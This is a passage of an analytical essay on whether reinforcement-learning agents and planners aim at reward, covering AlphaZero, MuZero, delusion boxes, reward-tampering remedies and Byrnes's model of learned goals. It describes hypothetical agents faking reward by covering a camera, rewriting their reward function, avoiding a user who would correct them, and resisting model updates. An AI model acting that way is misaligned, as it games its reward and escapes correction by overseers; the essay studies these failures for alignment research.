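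Turner argues that even if training keeps whatever earns the most reward, it need not produce reward seekers, because it selects just as strongly for anything that always goes along with reward. If an agent gets reward only at a goal, and the goal is the only red object around, then training favours reaching red objects too. Evolution selected people for passing on their genes, yet few people have that as their main aim. The convergence theorems for methods like Q-learning give little support to the view that agents seek reward, since they assume that the agent tries everything, which would soon destroy a robot.

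In the comments on Turner's essay, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano objected that a policy that chooses whatever leads to reward will tend to get more reward than one that completes the task, so gradient descent should usually find the reward-seeking policy. Steven Byrnes, another safety researcher, agreed with much of the essay but preferred the weaker claim that agents won't *necessarily* try to maximise reward. An agent whose early rewards all came with finished tasks might come to want finished tasks, reward, or both. If it wanted finished tasks and understood its situation, it could avoid experiences that would teach it to want reward.

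Christiano thought this would work only if reward matched the task almost perfectly. Lukas Finnveden sensibly suggested dividing the cases by how often and how much reward and task differ. Byrnes's story is plausible if they differ only in rare, drastic situations, such as when the agent takes over the button. It is less plausible if they often differ slightly, as when human raters reward answers that merely look good, because the agent then gets constant practice at choosing reward over the task.

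In September 2023 Turner added a note that the essay addresses model-free policy-gradient training, including REINFORCE and PPO. He later explained that only his analysis was limited to the model-free case and that he thought the lesson was more general, so the note did not mean that planners are a different matter.

### Does a planner optimise reward?

The writer Gwern Branwen thinks that Turner's point about model-free agents does not apply to planners. A planner that simulates its options and scores the results by reward will pick the option with the most predicted reward, whatever process trained it. If AlphaZero were trained by artificial evolution, it would still search through possible games and score their endings as wins or losses. Branwen regards Turner's point as close to the familiar observation that organisms carry out adaptations rather than maximise fitness.

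Turner agrees that a planner optimises reward if it relies mainly on exhaustive search over an explicit reward. His example is AIXI, an idealised, uncomputable agent. But he denies that AlphaZero as a whole works this way. It learns a value function from the results of games, then improves its estimates by searching with that same function. In his view, this does not show that the system "cares" about the reward signal rather than something that correlated with reward in training, such as winning, capturing pieces or something stranger.

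Byrnes makes the simpler point that planners usually score an imagined future with a learned value function, because they have no reward to consult. I think Branwen needs to answer this. Byrnes gives the example of a future AI that considers inventing a new kind of microscope. No one could write a reward function that scores such a vague idea in advance, but a learned value function could score it. The agent would therefore plan to increase the learned value, which may or may not match the reward.

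### How AlphaZero chooses a move

*Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) describes how AlphaZero combines search with a neural network. The program knows the rules of the game. Its network takes a position $s$ and gives a probability for each move, along with a value $v$, which estimates the final result from −1 (loss) to +1 (win). Before each move, the program runs hundreds of simulations to build a tree of possible continuations. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues) gives the steps of the search in AlphaGo Zero, a predecessor that searches in almost the same way.

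**Selection.** Each simulation starts from the current position and moves down the tree. At every position it takes the move $a$ with the highest

$$Q(s,a) + c\,P(s,a)\,\frac{\sqrt{\sum_b N(s,b)}}{1+N(s,a)}$$

Here $Q(s,a)$ is the average score of the simulations through this move, $P(s,a)$ is the probability the network gave it, and $N(s,a)$ is its number of visits. The sum counts visits to all the moves $b$ from that position, and the constant $c$ sets how much the search explores. The second term is large for moves that the network favours but the search has rarely tried.

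The simulation stops when it reaches a new position. If the game isn't over, the network evaluates the position and outputs a score $v$. If the game is over, the score is the actual result under the rules.

**Backup.** The program then carries the score back along the path, counting it from the point of view of whichever player made each move. It adds one visit to each move and updates the average:

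$$Q_{\text{new}} = \frac{N Q + v}{N+1}$$

In competitive play, the program finally makes the move with the most visits.

Suppose $c = 1$ and the search has visited two possible moves 16 times in total. The first move has a probability of 0.6, 12 visits and an average of 0.2, so its selection score is 0.2 + 0.6 × 4/13 = 0.38. The second has a probability of 0.4, 4 visits and an average of 0.1, so its score is 0.1 + 0.4 × 4/5 = 0.42, and the next simulation tries it. If that simulation ends in checkmate, it scores +1 under the rules, and the second move's average rises to (4 × 0.1 + 1)/5 = 0.28. This average combines one actual result with four estimates by the network.

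Reward also enters through training. After each game against itself, AlphaZero adjusts the network to bring $v$ closer to the actual result and its move probabilities closer to the proportions of visits in the search. Branwen therefore calls the network a cache, a store of answers that search has already worked out. He argues that with enough search, the program would reach the real endings of the game and errors in the cache would no longer matter. This kind of search does provably converge on perfect play as the number of simulations grows without limit.

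He also notes that Go programs using tree search give up territory when they are ahead, to make the win safer, and take big risks when they are behind. This makes sense if they are maximising the chance of winning, but not if they are maximising territory or captures, so it is good evidence against captures as the target. It does not show whether they aim at reward or learned value, because AlphaZero's value network also learned from wins and losses and would favour the same safe moves. No legal move in Go could show whether a program aims at winning or at the reward for winning.

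Turner has cited AlphaZero's strength without search as evidence for his view. AlphaGo Zero's network, playing its most probable move with no lookahead, had a rating of 3,055, close to the 3,144 of the version of AlphaGo that beat the European champion in 2015. With search, AlphaGo Zero reached 5,185. A 200-point gap means the stronger player wins about 75% of games, so with a gap of more than 2,000 points, the network alone would almost never beat the full program.

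These ratings show how much looking ahead adds, but they do not settle the dispute, because the search gets most of its scores from the network, at least until the game is nearly over. Turner has suggested that the key factor is how much of an agent's computation comes from search at runtime. That can't be quite right, because search could account for nearly all of the computation while hardly ever using reward.

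### Looking one step ahead or two

In the maze, reward and learned value differ as soon as the cheese spoils, so it is easy to see which one a planner follows. The mixed agent described earlier looked one turn ahead, used its old values for the junctions, and turned left towards the spoiled cheese. It would have turned right if it had looked two turns ahead with the same model and old values. Each score below is the predicted reward plus, if the lookahead ends at a junction, the learned value of that junction.

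| Steps ahead | Score for left | Score for right | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 + 4 = 4 | 0 + 3 = 3 | left |
| 2 | 0 + 1 = 1 | 0 + 3 = 3 | right |

The one-step planner chooses wrongly even though its model is correct, so having a model doesn't guarantee goal-directed choice in the psychologists' sense. The planner also has to plan far enough ahead to reach the outcome that changed, or update its learned values.

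AlphaZero's averaging would change the choice gradually. The first simulation to reach A would score 4, and each later one that went on to the cheese would score 1, so the average for turning left would fall from 4 to 2.5, then 2, then 1.75. If the simulations through B always reached the right-hand box, the average for turning right would stay at 3. One simulation that reaches the cheese is therefore enough to bring the average for left below the average for right, though the program might need a few more before right had the most visits. Branwen's convergence argument works here because the maze is tiny and search soon reaches the boxes.

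Longer tasks give the learned value much more weight. *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues, 2019) used a discount factor of 0.997 for Atari games. If an agent with that discount expected the same reward at every step forever, a five-step plan would get only 1.5% of its score from predicted rewards and the rest from the learned value at the end. A 100-step plan would still get only 26% from predicted rewards. In chess and Go, reward comes only at the end of the game, so a simulation that doesn't reach an ending gets its whole score from the learned value.

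### A model that predicts only what planning needs

MuZero, introduced by Schrittwieser and colleagues, plans without being given the rules. One part of its network turns recent observations into a hidden state, which is a list of numbers. A second part predicts the immediate reward and the next hidden state from a hidden state and a possible action. A third part predicts a policy and a value from each hidden state. MuZero runs a tree search much like AlphaZero's, but over hidden states instead of board positions.

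To train its model, MuZero takes a stretch of actual play, feeds the same actions into the model for five steps, and adjusts the whole network to reduce errors in the predicted rewards, values and policies. This training doesn't require the hidden state to match the board or contain enough information to redraw the screen. Schrittwieser and colleagues write that the hidden state has "no semantics of environment state attached to it". *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, calls this a value-equivalent model. A plan should be worth the same in the model as in the real environment, even if nothing else matches.

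If two boxes in the maze held cheese and bread, both worth 3, a value-equivalent model could treat them as the same box. A MuZero trained only in the original maze may therefore fail the revaluation test however far ahead it looks, like the planner whose model stored rewards but not cheese. (It might do better if training had included many such changes, because it could have learned to take the tasting into account.)

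MuZero also can't get the result from the rules when a simulated game ends, as AlphaZero does, so its search always uses the network's predictions. More search therefore brings MuZero closer to the best plan according to its model, which may not be the best plan in the real game. This makes Branwen's convergence argument much weaker for MuZero than for AlphaZero.

In Go, MuZero's search worked as well as a search with a perfect simulator, even when it had 10 seconds per move after training with about 0.1 seconds. In Atari games, improvement levelled off at around 100 simulations per move, and MuZero already played well using only its policy. Schrittwieser and colleagues suggest that the policy had learned the benefits of search during training, which fits Branwen's description of the network as a cache.

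He, Moerland and colleagues (2023), in *What model does MuZero learn?*, tested the model more directly. They trained 30 agents to balance a pole on a cart, 30 to land a spacecraft in a simple simulator and 20 to play the Atari game Breakout. For a given sequence of $h$ actions, they measured how far the model's predicted rewards $\hat r$ were from the actual rewards $r$:

$$\left|\sum_{k=0}^{h-1}\gamma^k r_{t+k} - \sum_{k=0}^{h-1}\gamma^k \hat{r}_{t+k}\right|$$

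The error was close to zero over short stretches but grew with the number of steps, even when the agent followed its usual policy. It was also larger for sequences that the agent was unlikely to choose. In the pole and landing tasks, models from early in training poorly predicted how well the agent's later, better policies would do. This is a problem for planning because a planner can't pick out a better policy if its model doesn't predict that the policy is better.

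He and colleagues then measured what the model alone contributed to planning. They replaced the value network with random play inside the model, and compared searches with and without guidance from the learned policy. Without guidance, search had some success at balancing the pole but failed completely at landing and Breakout. With guidance, search improved on the policy in the pole and landing tasks, though much less than search with a perfect model, and didn't beat the policy in Breakout. The policy seems to have kept the search among familiar actions, where the model was more accurate.

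The full MuZero, with its value network restored, did much better with planning than without it in all three tasks. He and colleagues point out that some of this benefit may have come from the value network. The environments were small and predictable, so the results may not carry over to Go or to later versions of MuZero with extra training objectives. In these tasks, though, the search mostly refined what the agent already did and could do little to find reward that its past behaviour had never led to.

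Turner imagined an agent that avoids a highly rewarding blueberry because it foresees that eating it would change what it wants later. In the comments on Turner's essay, Jacob Cannell replied that an agent able to foresee this could also foresee the reward, and would go for the blueberry. He bet that EfficientZero, a descendant of MuZero, would do so. He may well be right if the agent has eaten blueberries before, but if it hasn't, the results on MuZero suggest that its model could easily mispredict the reward.

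### Which claims survive

Turner's basic claim that an agent can learn from reward without having reward as its goal still holds. His prediction that reward will rarely be a trained agent's main goal is less certain. In 2022 he asked why an agent early in training would think about reward any more than about the colour of the walls. In 2025 he wrote that he had not understood how pretraining on text could give a language model thoughts about reward before reinforcement learning began, and that training on human feedback might well strengthen those thoughts. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* suggests that training might also favour a single goal that applies in every context. Turner still maintains that when language models cheat on tasks, they are usually finding unintended solutions rather than pursuing reward for its own sake.

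Branwen is right about planners that have an accurate model, search all the way to the outcomes and score them by reward. The two-step planner in the maze is such a planner, and AlphaZero comes close near the end of a game. In an opening, however, AlphaZero mostly maximises the estimates of its value network, as Byrnes says. More search would bring its choices closer to those that maximise reward, but the choices it makes with 800 simulations can differ from those it would make with unlimited search. Byrnes expects the difference to persist in much more capable agents, because the world keeps changing, there are too many possible actions to try them all, and some mistakes are irreversible.

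The dispute led to a forum question, *when is reward ever the optimization target*, and a request for theorems or experiments showing which algorithms optimise reward. One answer was that a model-free algorithm may learn something that optimises reward, while a model-based algorithm may learn something that doesn't. That seems right. In the maze, even the same planner, with the same model and learned values, can either optimise reward or fail to, depending on how far ahead it looks.

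A planner that scores outcomes by reward can either work out the reward from a predicted state or predict the reward directly. AlphaZero predicts a board and applies the rules to it, so its search contains no plans for tampering with the score. MuZero takes the second approach, and its training does not require it to represent the board.

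## The view that a planner can aim at the world itself

Designers can also leave reward out of planning. The planner then predicts states of the world and scores them with a utility function, a rule that assigns each state a number, much as AlphaZero scores finished games. *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics*, a paper on the goals of advanced AI, describes the general design as a utility function that "encodes value for states of affairs".

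On this view, a planner can quite literally have a world state as its goal, because it acts as it does on the prediction that its actions will bring that state about. The planner chooses the plan with the highest score, and the two ways of scoring a plan are:

$$
\begin{aligned}
\text{by reward:}\quad & \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{k\ge 0}\gamma^k\, r_{t+k}\;\Big|\;\text{plan}\Big]\\
\text{by modelled state:}\quad & \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{k\ge 0}\gamma^k\, U(w_{t+k})\;\Big|\;\text{plan}\Big]
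\end{aligned}
$$

In both lines, the agent's world model supplies the probabilities for the average. The first line adds up the rewards the model predicts the agent will receive, and the second adds up the utility $U$ of the predicted states. Maximizing either quantity often selects the same plan. But a reward is a signal that will arrive later through some device, and a plan can interfere with that device. The planner applies $U$ to a prediction while it is planning, so its later actions cannot change the result.

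### Fooling the camera

Suppose a robot's task is to put a block in a bin by the end of the day. A camera over the bin sends a reward of 1 if it detects the block there and 0 otherwise. If the robot tries to move the block, it succeeds with probability 0.8, and the camera sends the correct reward. The robot could instead tape a photograph of a full bin over the lens. The reward would then certainly be 1, but the block would never get into the bin. Let $U$ be 1 if the block is in the bin and 0 otherwise.

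| Plan | Expected camera reward | Expected utility of the modelled state |
|---|---|---|
| Do the work | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Cover the lens | 1 | 0 |

A robot that maximises reward computed from its camera image covers the lens with a photograph, while one that scores the world states its model predicts does the task. Both robots can use the same world model, which predicts that the photograph will fool the camera. A better model would only increase the first robot's confidence that covering the lens will earn reward.

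It makes sense to say that the second robot's goal is the block's position rather than its own belief that the block is in the bin. Suppose that covering the lens also erases the robot's memory of having done so, so that it later trusts the camera and is certain that the block is in the bin. A robot that aimed at its own later belief would score covering the lens at 1 and honest work at 0.8. The second robot, which scores modelled states, still gives covering the lens 0, because it judges the plan by what it knows beforehand.

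*Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (Ring and Orseau, 2011) studies a general version of the photograph, called the delusion box. With each action, the agent can send the box a program that rewrites the agent's observations before they arrive. The paper's agents are variants of AIXI, which plans by averaging over all the computable environments that fit its history.

A reinforcement learner can program the box to show it the maximum reward of 1 at every step. Let $P$ be its probability that the box exists and $\bar r$ the average reward it expects if the box exists but it doesn't use it. Using the box is worth at least $P$. Not using it is worth at most $P\bar r + (1-P)$, even if the agent would get perfect rewards in a world without a box. It will therefore use the box, at the latest, when

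$$P > \frac{1}{2-\bar r}$$

With an average reward of 0.8, the agent needs to be about 83% sure that the box exists, and it can become that sure by exploring.

Ring and Orseau's "goal-seeking" agent suggests that replacing reward with a goal is not enough. Its utility is 1 when it reaches the goal and 0 otherwise, but this is calculated from its observations alone. It therefore also uses the box, to show itself the shortest series of observations that counts as success. An agent that seeks correct predictions uses the box to make its observations easy to predict. Only an agent that seeks knowledge mostly avoids the box, because it learns little from observations it wrote itself. Ring and Orseau argue for these results but do not fully prove them.

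### From histories to states

Dewey (2011), in *Learning What to Value*, argued that reinforcement learners would alter their surroundings to get reward whether or not this served their designers. He proposed agents that maximise utility instead. If the designers aren't sure which utility function they want, the agent starts with several candidates and learns which is right. It scores a possible history $h$ of actions and observations by

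$$\sum_U P(U \mid h)\,U(h)$$

where $P(U\mid h)$ is the probability that $U$ is the right utility function, given that history.

*value learners and wireheading*, a forum post on Dewey's design, gives the example of a drone that delivers a sandwich to its owner's home or workplace. Suppose the owner is equally likely to be at either place, a correct delivery scores 1, and finding out where the owner is lowers the score by 0.05. Flying straight to either place has an expected score of 0.5. Finding out first scores 0.95, because the drone evaluates each delivery with the probabilities it would have after learning the answer. If it used its present probabilities throughout, finding out first would score only 0.45, less than flying straight to either place.

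Dewey's candidates are functions of the agent's history, and such a function could still look only at observations, as the goal-seeking agent's does. Hibbard (2011), in *Model-based Utility Functions*, added a step that gets from the history to a state. The agent first infers the program $q$ that best explains its history, with a preference for short programs. This program has internal variables, which might include one for whether the block is in the bin. The utility function then reads those variables:

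$$u(h) = \sum_z P(z \mid h, q)\; u_q(h, z)$$

Here $z$ is a possible sequence of the program's internal states, and $P(z \mid h,q)$ is its probability given the history. In the bin example, the sum reduces to the probability that the block is in the bin.

Hibbard got the idea from thinking about his dogs. He couldn't see or hear them, but he was confident they were resting in the kitchen and reasonably happy. He based this on a mental model he had built from past observations. He also noted that a film deludes his senses without misleading him about the dogs, because he knows it is make-believe.

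The history has to include the agent's actions. After taping up the photograph, the robot sees the same full bin that it would see if the block were there, and it can tell the two situations apart only by its record of using the tape. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014), which restates the idea, makes utility depend on the entire history because the model depends on it. Mathematically, the utility of a modelled state is therefore still a function of the history. But the agent uses the history as evidence about the state, much as a doctor who wants her patient to recover uses test results.

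*Reinforcement learning with imperceptible rewards* describes the same substitution for rewards that an agent can never perceive. Replacing such a reward with its expected value, given what the agent has perceived, leaves expected utility unchanged. But it changes regret, which is how far the agent falls short of one that knew the true environment from the start. After the substitution, the better-informed agent has to calculate reward as if it didn't know the environment, so regret no longer measures all the utility lost through not knowing it.

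Hibbard tested his proposal on two toy problems. In the simpler one, a switch keeps its setting for four steps and then gets a new random one. The agent earns 1 whenever its previous action matches the current setting, and it can overwrite its own view of the switch. If it watches the switch, it can predict three of every four settings and must guess the other, so it averages 0.75 × 1 + 0.25 × 0.5 = 0.875. If it overwrites its view, it averages 0.5, so it leaves its view alone. In the other problem, the agent must infer a hidden variable from two it can observe, using a pattern that fails 1% of the time. It again leaves its view alone, because it needs fresh observations to keep its estimates accurate.

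Hibbard acknowledges that these examples are not a general proof. They also depend on the agents needing information. In a perfectly predictable world, an agent that had learned the model would neither lose nor gain anything by blinding itself. The robot at the bin has a different reason to leave the lens alone, which is that it would be covering the lens instead of putting the block in the bin. If it could put the block in the bin first, it would be indifferent to covering the lens afterwards.

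### Judging plans by the present reward function

An agent that values the right states now might still replace its utility function with one that is easier to satisfy. Hibbard proved that his agent would not do this if it makes only changes that its current utility function scores as strict improvements, and if the environment can't read or alter its program.

*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) applies similar reasoning to reward. It distinguishes tampering with the reward function from tampering with the function's inputs. The robot would tamper with the function by reprogramming the camera's computer to send 1 whatever the camera sees, and with the inputs by taping up the photograph.

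Their remedy for the first, which they trace to the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber, is to judge plans by the reward function in force at the time of planning. Let $\Theta_t$ stand for the settings of the reward function at time $t$. An ordinary agent and a revised one, planning at time $k$, maximise respectively

$$\sum_{t>k} R(w_t;\Theta_t) \qquad\text{and}\qquad \sum_{t>k} R(w_t;\Theta_k)$$

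Under the first sum, reprogramming the computer scores highly because the new settings will give every state a reward of 1. The second sum uses the present reward function as $U$. The robot predicts that reprogramming would result in an empty bin, and the present settings give that state a reward of 0.

Everitt and colleagues illustrate this with a grid containing rocks and diamonds. The designers want diamonds delivered, but the reward function initially rewards rocks by mistake. If the agent visits its user, the user corrects the reward function. The agent can also change the reward function itself by stepping on certain squares. An ordinary reward maximiser changes it to reward both rocks and diamonds, then collects both. A planner that uses its present reward function, and foresees how a correction would change its later choices, avoids the user and keeps collecting rocks. It has a stable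 goal about the world, but the goal is wrong. If the planner ignores this effect on its later choices, it has no reason to avoid the user and ends up collecting diamonds.

This does not prevent tampering with the camera, because if the present reward function takes images as input, the photograph still earns 1 under the present settings. Everitt and colleagues therefore adopt Hibbard's idea of applying the reward function to the agent's beliefs about the state. They argue that a planner has no reason to tamper with its reward function or that function's inputs if it uses both remedies and also ignores the effect of future changes to its reward function and model.

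This conclusion holds only if the reward function interprets the beliefs correctly, and if the agent's reward function and model affect the world only through its actions. For example, if people will cooperate with the agent only after inspecting its reward function, the agent has a reason to change that function. *Embedded Agency* (2019) contrasts AIXI-style agents, which interact with their environment from outside, with agents that, like any real robot, are part of the world and must also deal with threats from their own subsystems.

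### Can reward teach an agent to care about the world?

*Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* (Cohen, Hutter and Osborne, 2022) argues that a designer who can't write down the right utility function can't rely on reward to teach it to a sufficiently advanced agent. When people send a large reward to indicate that the world is satisfactory, the agent may conclude that they were satisfied by sending the reward, and "no observation can refute that."

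Suppose a robot that has never tampered with its camera is trying to learn what earns reward. The world explanation is that it gets a reward of 1 when the block is in the bin, and the signal explanation is that it gets 1 when the camera reports success. Both explanations fit all its data equally well, so the data don't change their relative probabilities.

The robot can test which explanation is right by covering the lens with the photograph for one day and then removing it. If it gives the signal explanation probability $p$, its expected reward that day is $p$, compared with 0.8 for working, so testing lowers the day's expected reward by $0.8-p$. If the signal explanation is right, the robot can get 1 instead of 0.8 on every later day. Before the test, the expected gain is therefore $0.2p$ per later day.

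| Probability of the signal explanation | Cost of the test | Average gain per later day | Later days to break even |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 3 |
| 0.01 | 0.79 | 0.002 | 395 |

The test has only one possible result, because the reward is whatever the camera sends. The robot receives a reward of 1, rejects the explanation that reward depends on the world, and learns to cover the lens. *future ai could present a serious danger to humans*, a University of Oxford article, reports the broader conclusion of Cohen and colleagues that a sufficiently advanced agent of this kind would outcompete people for resources such as energy.

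The argument holds only if the agent thinks of the signal explanation, gives it a reasonable probability, cares enough about the future to test it, and is able to tamper. The first condition is easy to grant for an advanced agent, since the signal explanation correctly describes how its reward arrives. The second and third trade off, because an agent that cares more about the future would run the test at a lower probability. With a discount factor of 0.99 per day, all later days together are worth 99 undiscounted days. The robot in the first row of the table would run the test, but the one in the second row would not. The last condition depends on how well people guard the camera. A strong initial bias towards the world explanation would prevent the test, but someone would have to build that bias in.

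The argument also assumes an agent that plans to get whatever it has learned to predict from its rewards, and Turner disputes that most trained networks work this way. Reward need not be such an agent's ultimate goal. An agent that wanted to succeed for some other reason, and used reward to determine what counts as success, would run the same test.

Cohen and colleagues discuss several ways to avoid the problem, including myopia and risk aversion, and have concerns about all of them. In the bin example, a robot that maximises only today's reward covers the lens only if $p$ is above 0.8. A robot that judges each plan by whichever explanation predicts less reward scores covering the lens at 0 and working at 0.8. Both robots may keep working, but neither has learned that the block is what matters.

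The argument doesn't apply to a planner with a fixed $U$, because such a planner doesn't use reward to find out what to value. It does apply if people train $U$ from feedback. Dewey's learner depends on $P(U \mid h)$, a rule that gives the probability that $U$ is the right utility function given the history $h$. Everitt and colleagues point out that an agent that never observes the intended reward can't learn such a rule from its own data, so the designers have to supply it. If the rule treats feedback from a covered lens as good evidence, the agent will learn the wrong values.

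### Pointing at a variable in a learned model

Wyeth and Hutter (2025) gave a good mathematical account of ideal agents with general utility functions in *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*. They replaced AIXI's sum of rewards with a utility function of the whole history, and proved that a best policy exists if the function is continuous, which means roughly that histories that agree for long enough have nearly the same utility. Without continuity there may be no best policy. For example, if acting for the first time at step $t$ is worth $1-1/t$ and never acting is worth 0, it is always better to wait one more step before acting. A discounted sum of Hibbard's utilities is continuous because distant events count for very little, so the theorem covers agents that score modelled states.

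Wyeth and Hutter also must decide how to value a history that stops, which one can interpret as the agent's death. In one of their examples, a safe action gives a reward of 1 per step, and a risky action gives 2 but has an even chance of ending the history. With weights of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on for successive steps, always choosing the safe action is worth 1 and always choosing the risky one is worth 2/3. But if the rewards stood for good things in the world that would continue after the agent's death, a utility function could count them, and the risky policy would be worth 2. An agent with a goal in the world may therefore have less reason to preserve itself than one that collects reward.

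The theorem takes the utility function as given, but writing one is the main difficulty with this view. Designers have to write $U$ before the agent has learned the model that $U$ is supposed to be defined on. Hibbard proposes giving the agent a specification, such as a description and pictures of John Smith and an account of what it means for him to be healthy. An algorithm later looks for matching structures in the learned model, but it may find several or none. For example, a description of a chessboard might match nothing in MuZero's hidden state.

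Scoring modelled states prevents tampering only if $U$ depends on the right variable. Suppose a hospital robot's model has one variable for John Smith's health and another for the health status in his medical record, and the two have nearly always agreed. If $U$ is matched to the record, the robot is still scoring predicted states of the world, as the formula requires, but its best plan may be to edit the record. This is the same problem as with the camera, whose output is also a state of the world.

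The AI safety researcher John Wentworth calls this the pointers problem. He argues that what people value depends on latent variables in their own models of the world, which may not correspond to anything in an AI's model, or even in the world. For example, John Smith's doctor thinks in terms of health, but the robot might predict what his body will do better than she can by tracking thousands of chemical quantities, none of which behaves like what she means by "health".

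Even a correct match may not last. de Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, imagines an agent that knows only classical physics and whose goal is to keep a region at a certain temperature, which it defines by the movement of atoms. If it switches to a quantum model that makes no reference to atoms, it can no longer evaluate its goal. De Blanc's proposed remedy is to translate new states into old ones. If $\phi(i \mid j)$ is the probability that new state $j$ corresponds to old state $i$, the new utility function is

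$$U_{\text{new}}(j) = \sum_i \phi(i \mid j)\; U_{\text{old}}(i)$$

A search program looks for translations in both directions that let each model predict the other's movements and observations as accurately as possible.

De Blanc tried this on an agent whose model of the world is a corridor of four squares and whose goal is to stand at the right-hand end. The agent then learns that the corridor has five squares. The best translation from ten runs matched the new right-hand end to the old one, so the agent's goal was still to reach the right-hand end. The new middle square corresponded about equally to the two old middle squares.

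That goal was easy to translate because the agent can see when it is at the end of the corridor. If its goal had been the third of the four squares, the same translation would give the new fourth square a utility of 1 and the new third square about 0.5, so the agent would go to the fourth. The old goal was both next to the right-hand end, like the new fourth square, and third from the left, like the new third square. Nothing in either model determines which of these positions mattered. De Blanc calls his method ad hoc and says that it would take too much computation for large models.

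Ordinary retraining can cause the same problem. Everitt and colleagues describe two models that each assign 90% probability to the world being in state 1. One encodes this as (0.9, 0.1) and the other as (0.1, 0.9). If a reward function reads the first number, replacing one model with the other would reverse its evaluation even though the world had not changed. A planner that predicted this might have a reason to keep its old model, and so to resist learning.

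*Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions*, a short defence of Hibbard's proposal, grants that the proposal requires an accurate model, but replies that agents with inaccurate models have much simpler problems. For example, someone who mistakes a pistol for a hair dryer may shoot himself while trying to dry his hair. The reply is fair for inaccurate models, but de Blanc's agent runs into trouble because its new model is more accurate than the old one.

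## The view that goals are learned concepts marked as valuable

Animals seem to get goals about the world without anyone writing a utility function for them in advance. For example, no gene specifies football, but people learn what it is, and some then make plans around it. Byrnes thinks future AI may get its goals in the same way. In *My AGI Threat Model* (2021), which describes a design he has since revised several times, a goal is a concept in the agent's learned world model that past reward has marked as good.

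The design has four parts. The world model learns to predict what the agent will observe, and forms latent variables for whatever helps it predict, such as cake or "differentiate both sides of the equation". The planner proposes a course of action, and the world model predicts its outcome. The value function takes the latent variables in that thought as input and returns a number for how good the thought is. The reward function responds to what actually happens and corrects the value function. Designers write the reward function (in animals, it evolved), while the other parts start random and keep learning for as long as the agent runs.

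### From a bite of cake to a plan

Byrnes gives the example of eating a bite of prinsesstårta, a Swedish cake. The sweet taste triggers a reward, and some algorithm in his brain has to determine which concept gets the credit. As a first approximation, he says, the credit goes to whatever he is thinking at that moment.

He doesn't commit himself to a formula, beyond expecting a relative of the rule that the Q-learner uses. The simplest version would give each concept a single mark $w_i$:

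$$V(z)=\sum_i w_i z_i \qquad\qquad w_i \leftarrow w_i+\eta\,\big(r-V(z)\big)\,z_i$$

Here $z_i$ is 1 if concept $i$ is part of the present thought and 0 otherwise. Suppose the step size $\eta$ is 0.25 and all marks start at 0. The agent eats cake in a café and gets a reward of 8. It expected 0, so the marks of "cake" and "café" both rise to 2. The next day it eats cake at home, expects 2 and gets 8, so the mark of "cake" rises to 3.5. Then it sits in the café without cake, expects 2 and gets 0, so the mark of "café" drops to 1.5.

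Later the planner is considering a walk in the park, which scores 1, when it thinks of a bakery it has only heard about. The world model predicts that going there would get it cake. The new thought scores 3.5, so the agent acts on it instead of taking the walk. The agent has never received a reward from that bakery, so a Q-learner would have nothing stored in its favour. Byrnes thinks people choose partly by comparing thoughts one after another like this, as when someone decides to go to the gym and then thinks of the café.

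Value can also spread from ends to means. If an AI wants to invent a better microscope and notices that a smaller laser would make this possible, the smaller laser should gain value too.

The rule can mark the wrong concept as valuable. Someone who wins a prize may come to value either hard work or lucky underwear. The order in which concepts are learned also matters. Once "cake" predicts the full reward of 8, no prediction error remains, so "candles" is not marked as valuable even if every later cake has candles on it. A concept that already predicts reward well tends to remain the goal, even if another would predict it equally well. Byrnes calls this "finders keepers" and relates it to an effect psychologists call blocking.

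Reward itself can become a goal, but only if the agent has a concept of reward (or of feeling good) and that concept is marked as valuable. Byrnes thinks this has happened in nearly all people, who want to feel good and also want other things.

### What an agent can and cannot like

The designers choose the reward function's input, which might be the state of a button, the answers the agent prints, or a camera image. The value function takes the world model's latent variables as input. Byrnes argues that each function therefore covers things the other doesn't.

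An agent can't like a pattern of sights and sounds that it has never encountered or conceived of, even if the pattern would trigger reward, because its world model contains no concept of the pattern to mark as valuable. For the same reason, it can't plan to bring the pattern about. Conversely, a person can like or dislike ideas that a simple reward function has no way to evaluate, such as the idea that the universe is infinite or the idea of surgery on the part of her brain that computes reward.

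One reader objected that a person who enjoys two kinds of cat surely already likes a third kind she has never heard of. Byrnes replied that she would like it if she thought of it, but doesn't like it yet. Few people would say they found their boyfriend cute a year before they knew he existed. Another reader pointed out that anyone who has played one sport can imagine a new game and form an opinion of it. This seems right, and it makes the limit looser than the football example suggests, because an agent can like anything its model can build from concepts it already has.

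On this view, an agent's goals concern the world as the agent conceives it. An agent can interpret the same camera image as "she is differentiating both sides of the equation" or "she is writing funny symbols", and value the two interpretations differently. A planner that scored only the image would have to give both the same value. The agent's conception can also be wrong, so its goals can concern things that don't exist. For example, someone who believes in ghosts can sincerely want to placate one.

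The difference in inputs isn't enough to give an agent goals of this kind. MuZero's value function also takes latent variables as input, yet its hidden state may contain nothing that corresponds to a piece on the board. Byrnes's conclusion depends a good deal on his assumption that the world model learns by predicting its observations, since that training favors representing even things that have never affected reward.

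### When is a value function correct?

Byrnes originally wrote that the value function would differ from the reward function because the two take different inputs. In the comments, Abram Demski, who works on the theory of rational agents, replied that nobody wants them to be equal. A value function is correct if it solves the Bellman equation for the given reward function and world model.

Demski's example is an agent that gets reward for being high up. Near the top of a slide its reward is high but its value is low, because it will soon be at the bottom. With invented numbers for four steps:

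| Position | Rewards | Reward now | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top of the slide | 3, 0, 0, 0 | 3 | 3 |
| Foot of the stairs | 0, 1, 2, 3 | 0 | 6 |

Byrnes replied with the example of going to a candy store. At first, he puts on his shoes because he imagines being back home ten minutes later, eating candy. Here, he said, the value function is predicting what the reward function will do when he eats. After many trips, he puts on his shoes without imagining the candy, because his brain has stored that good things follow from doing so. He thought brains did both, with a continuum between the two.

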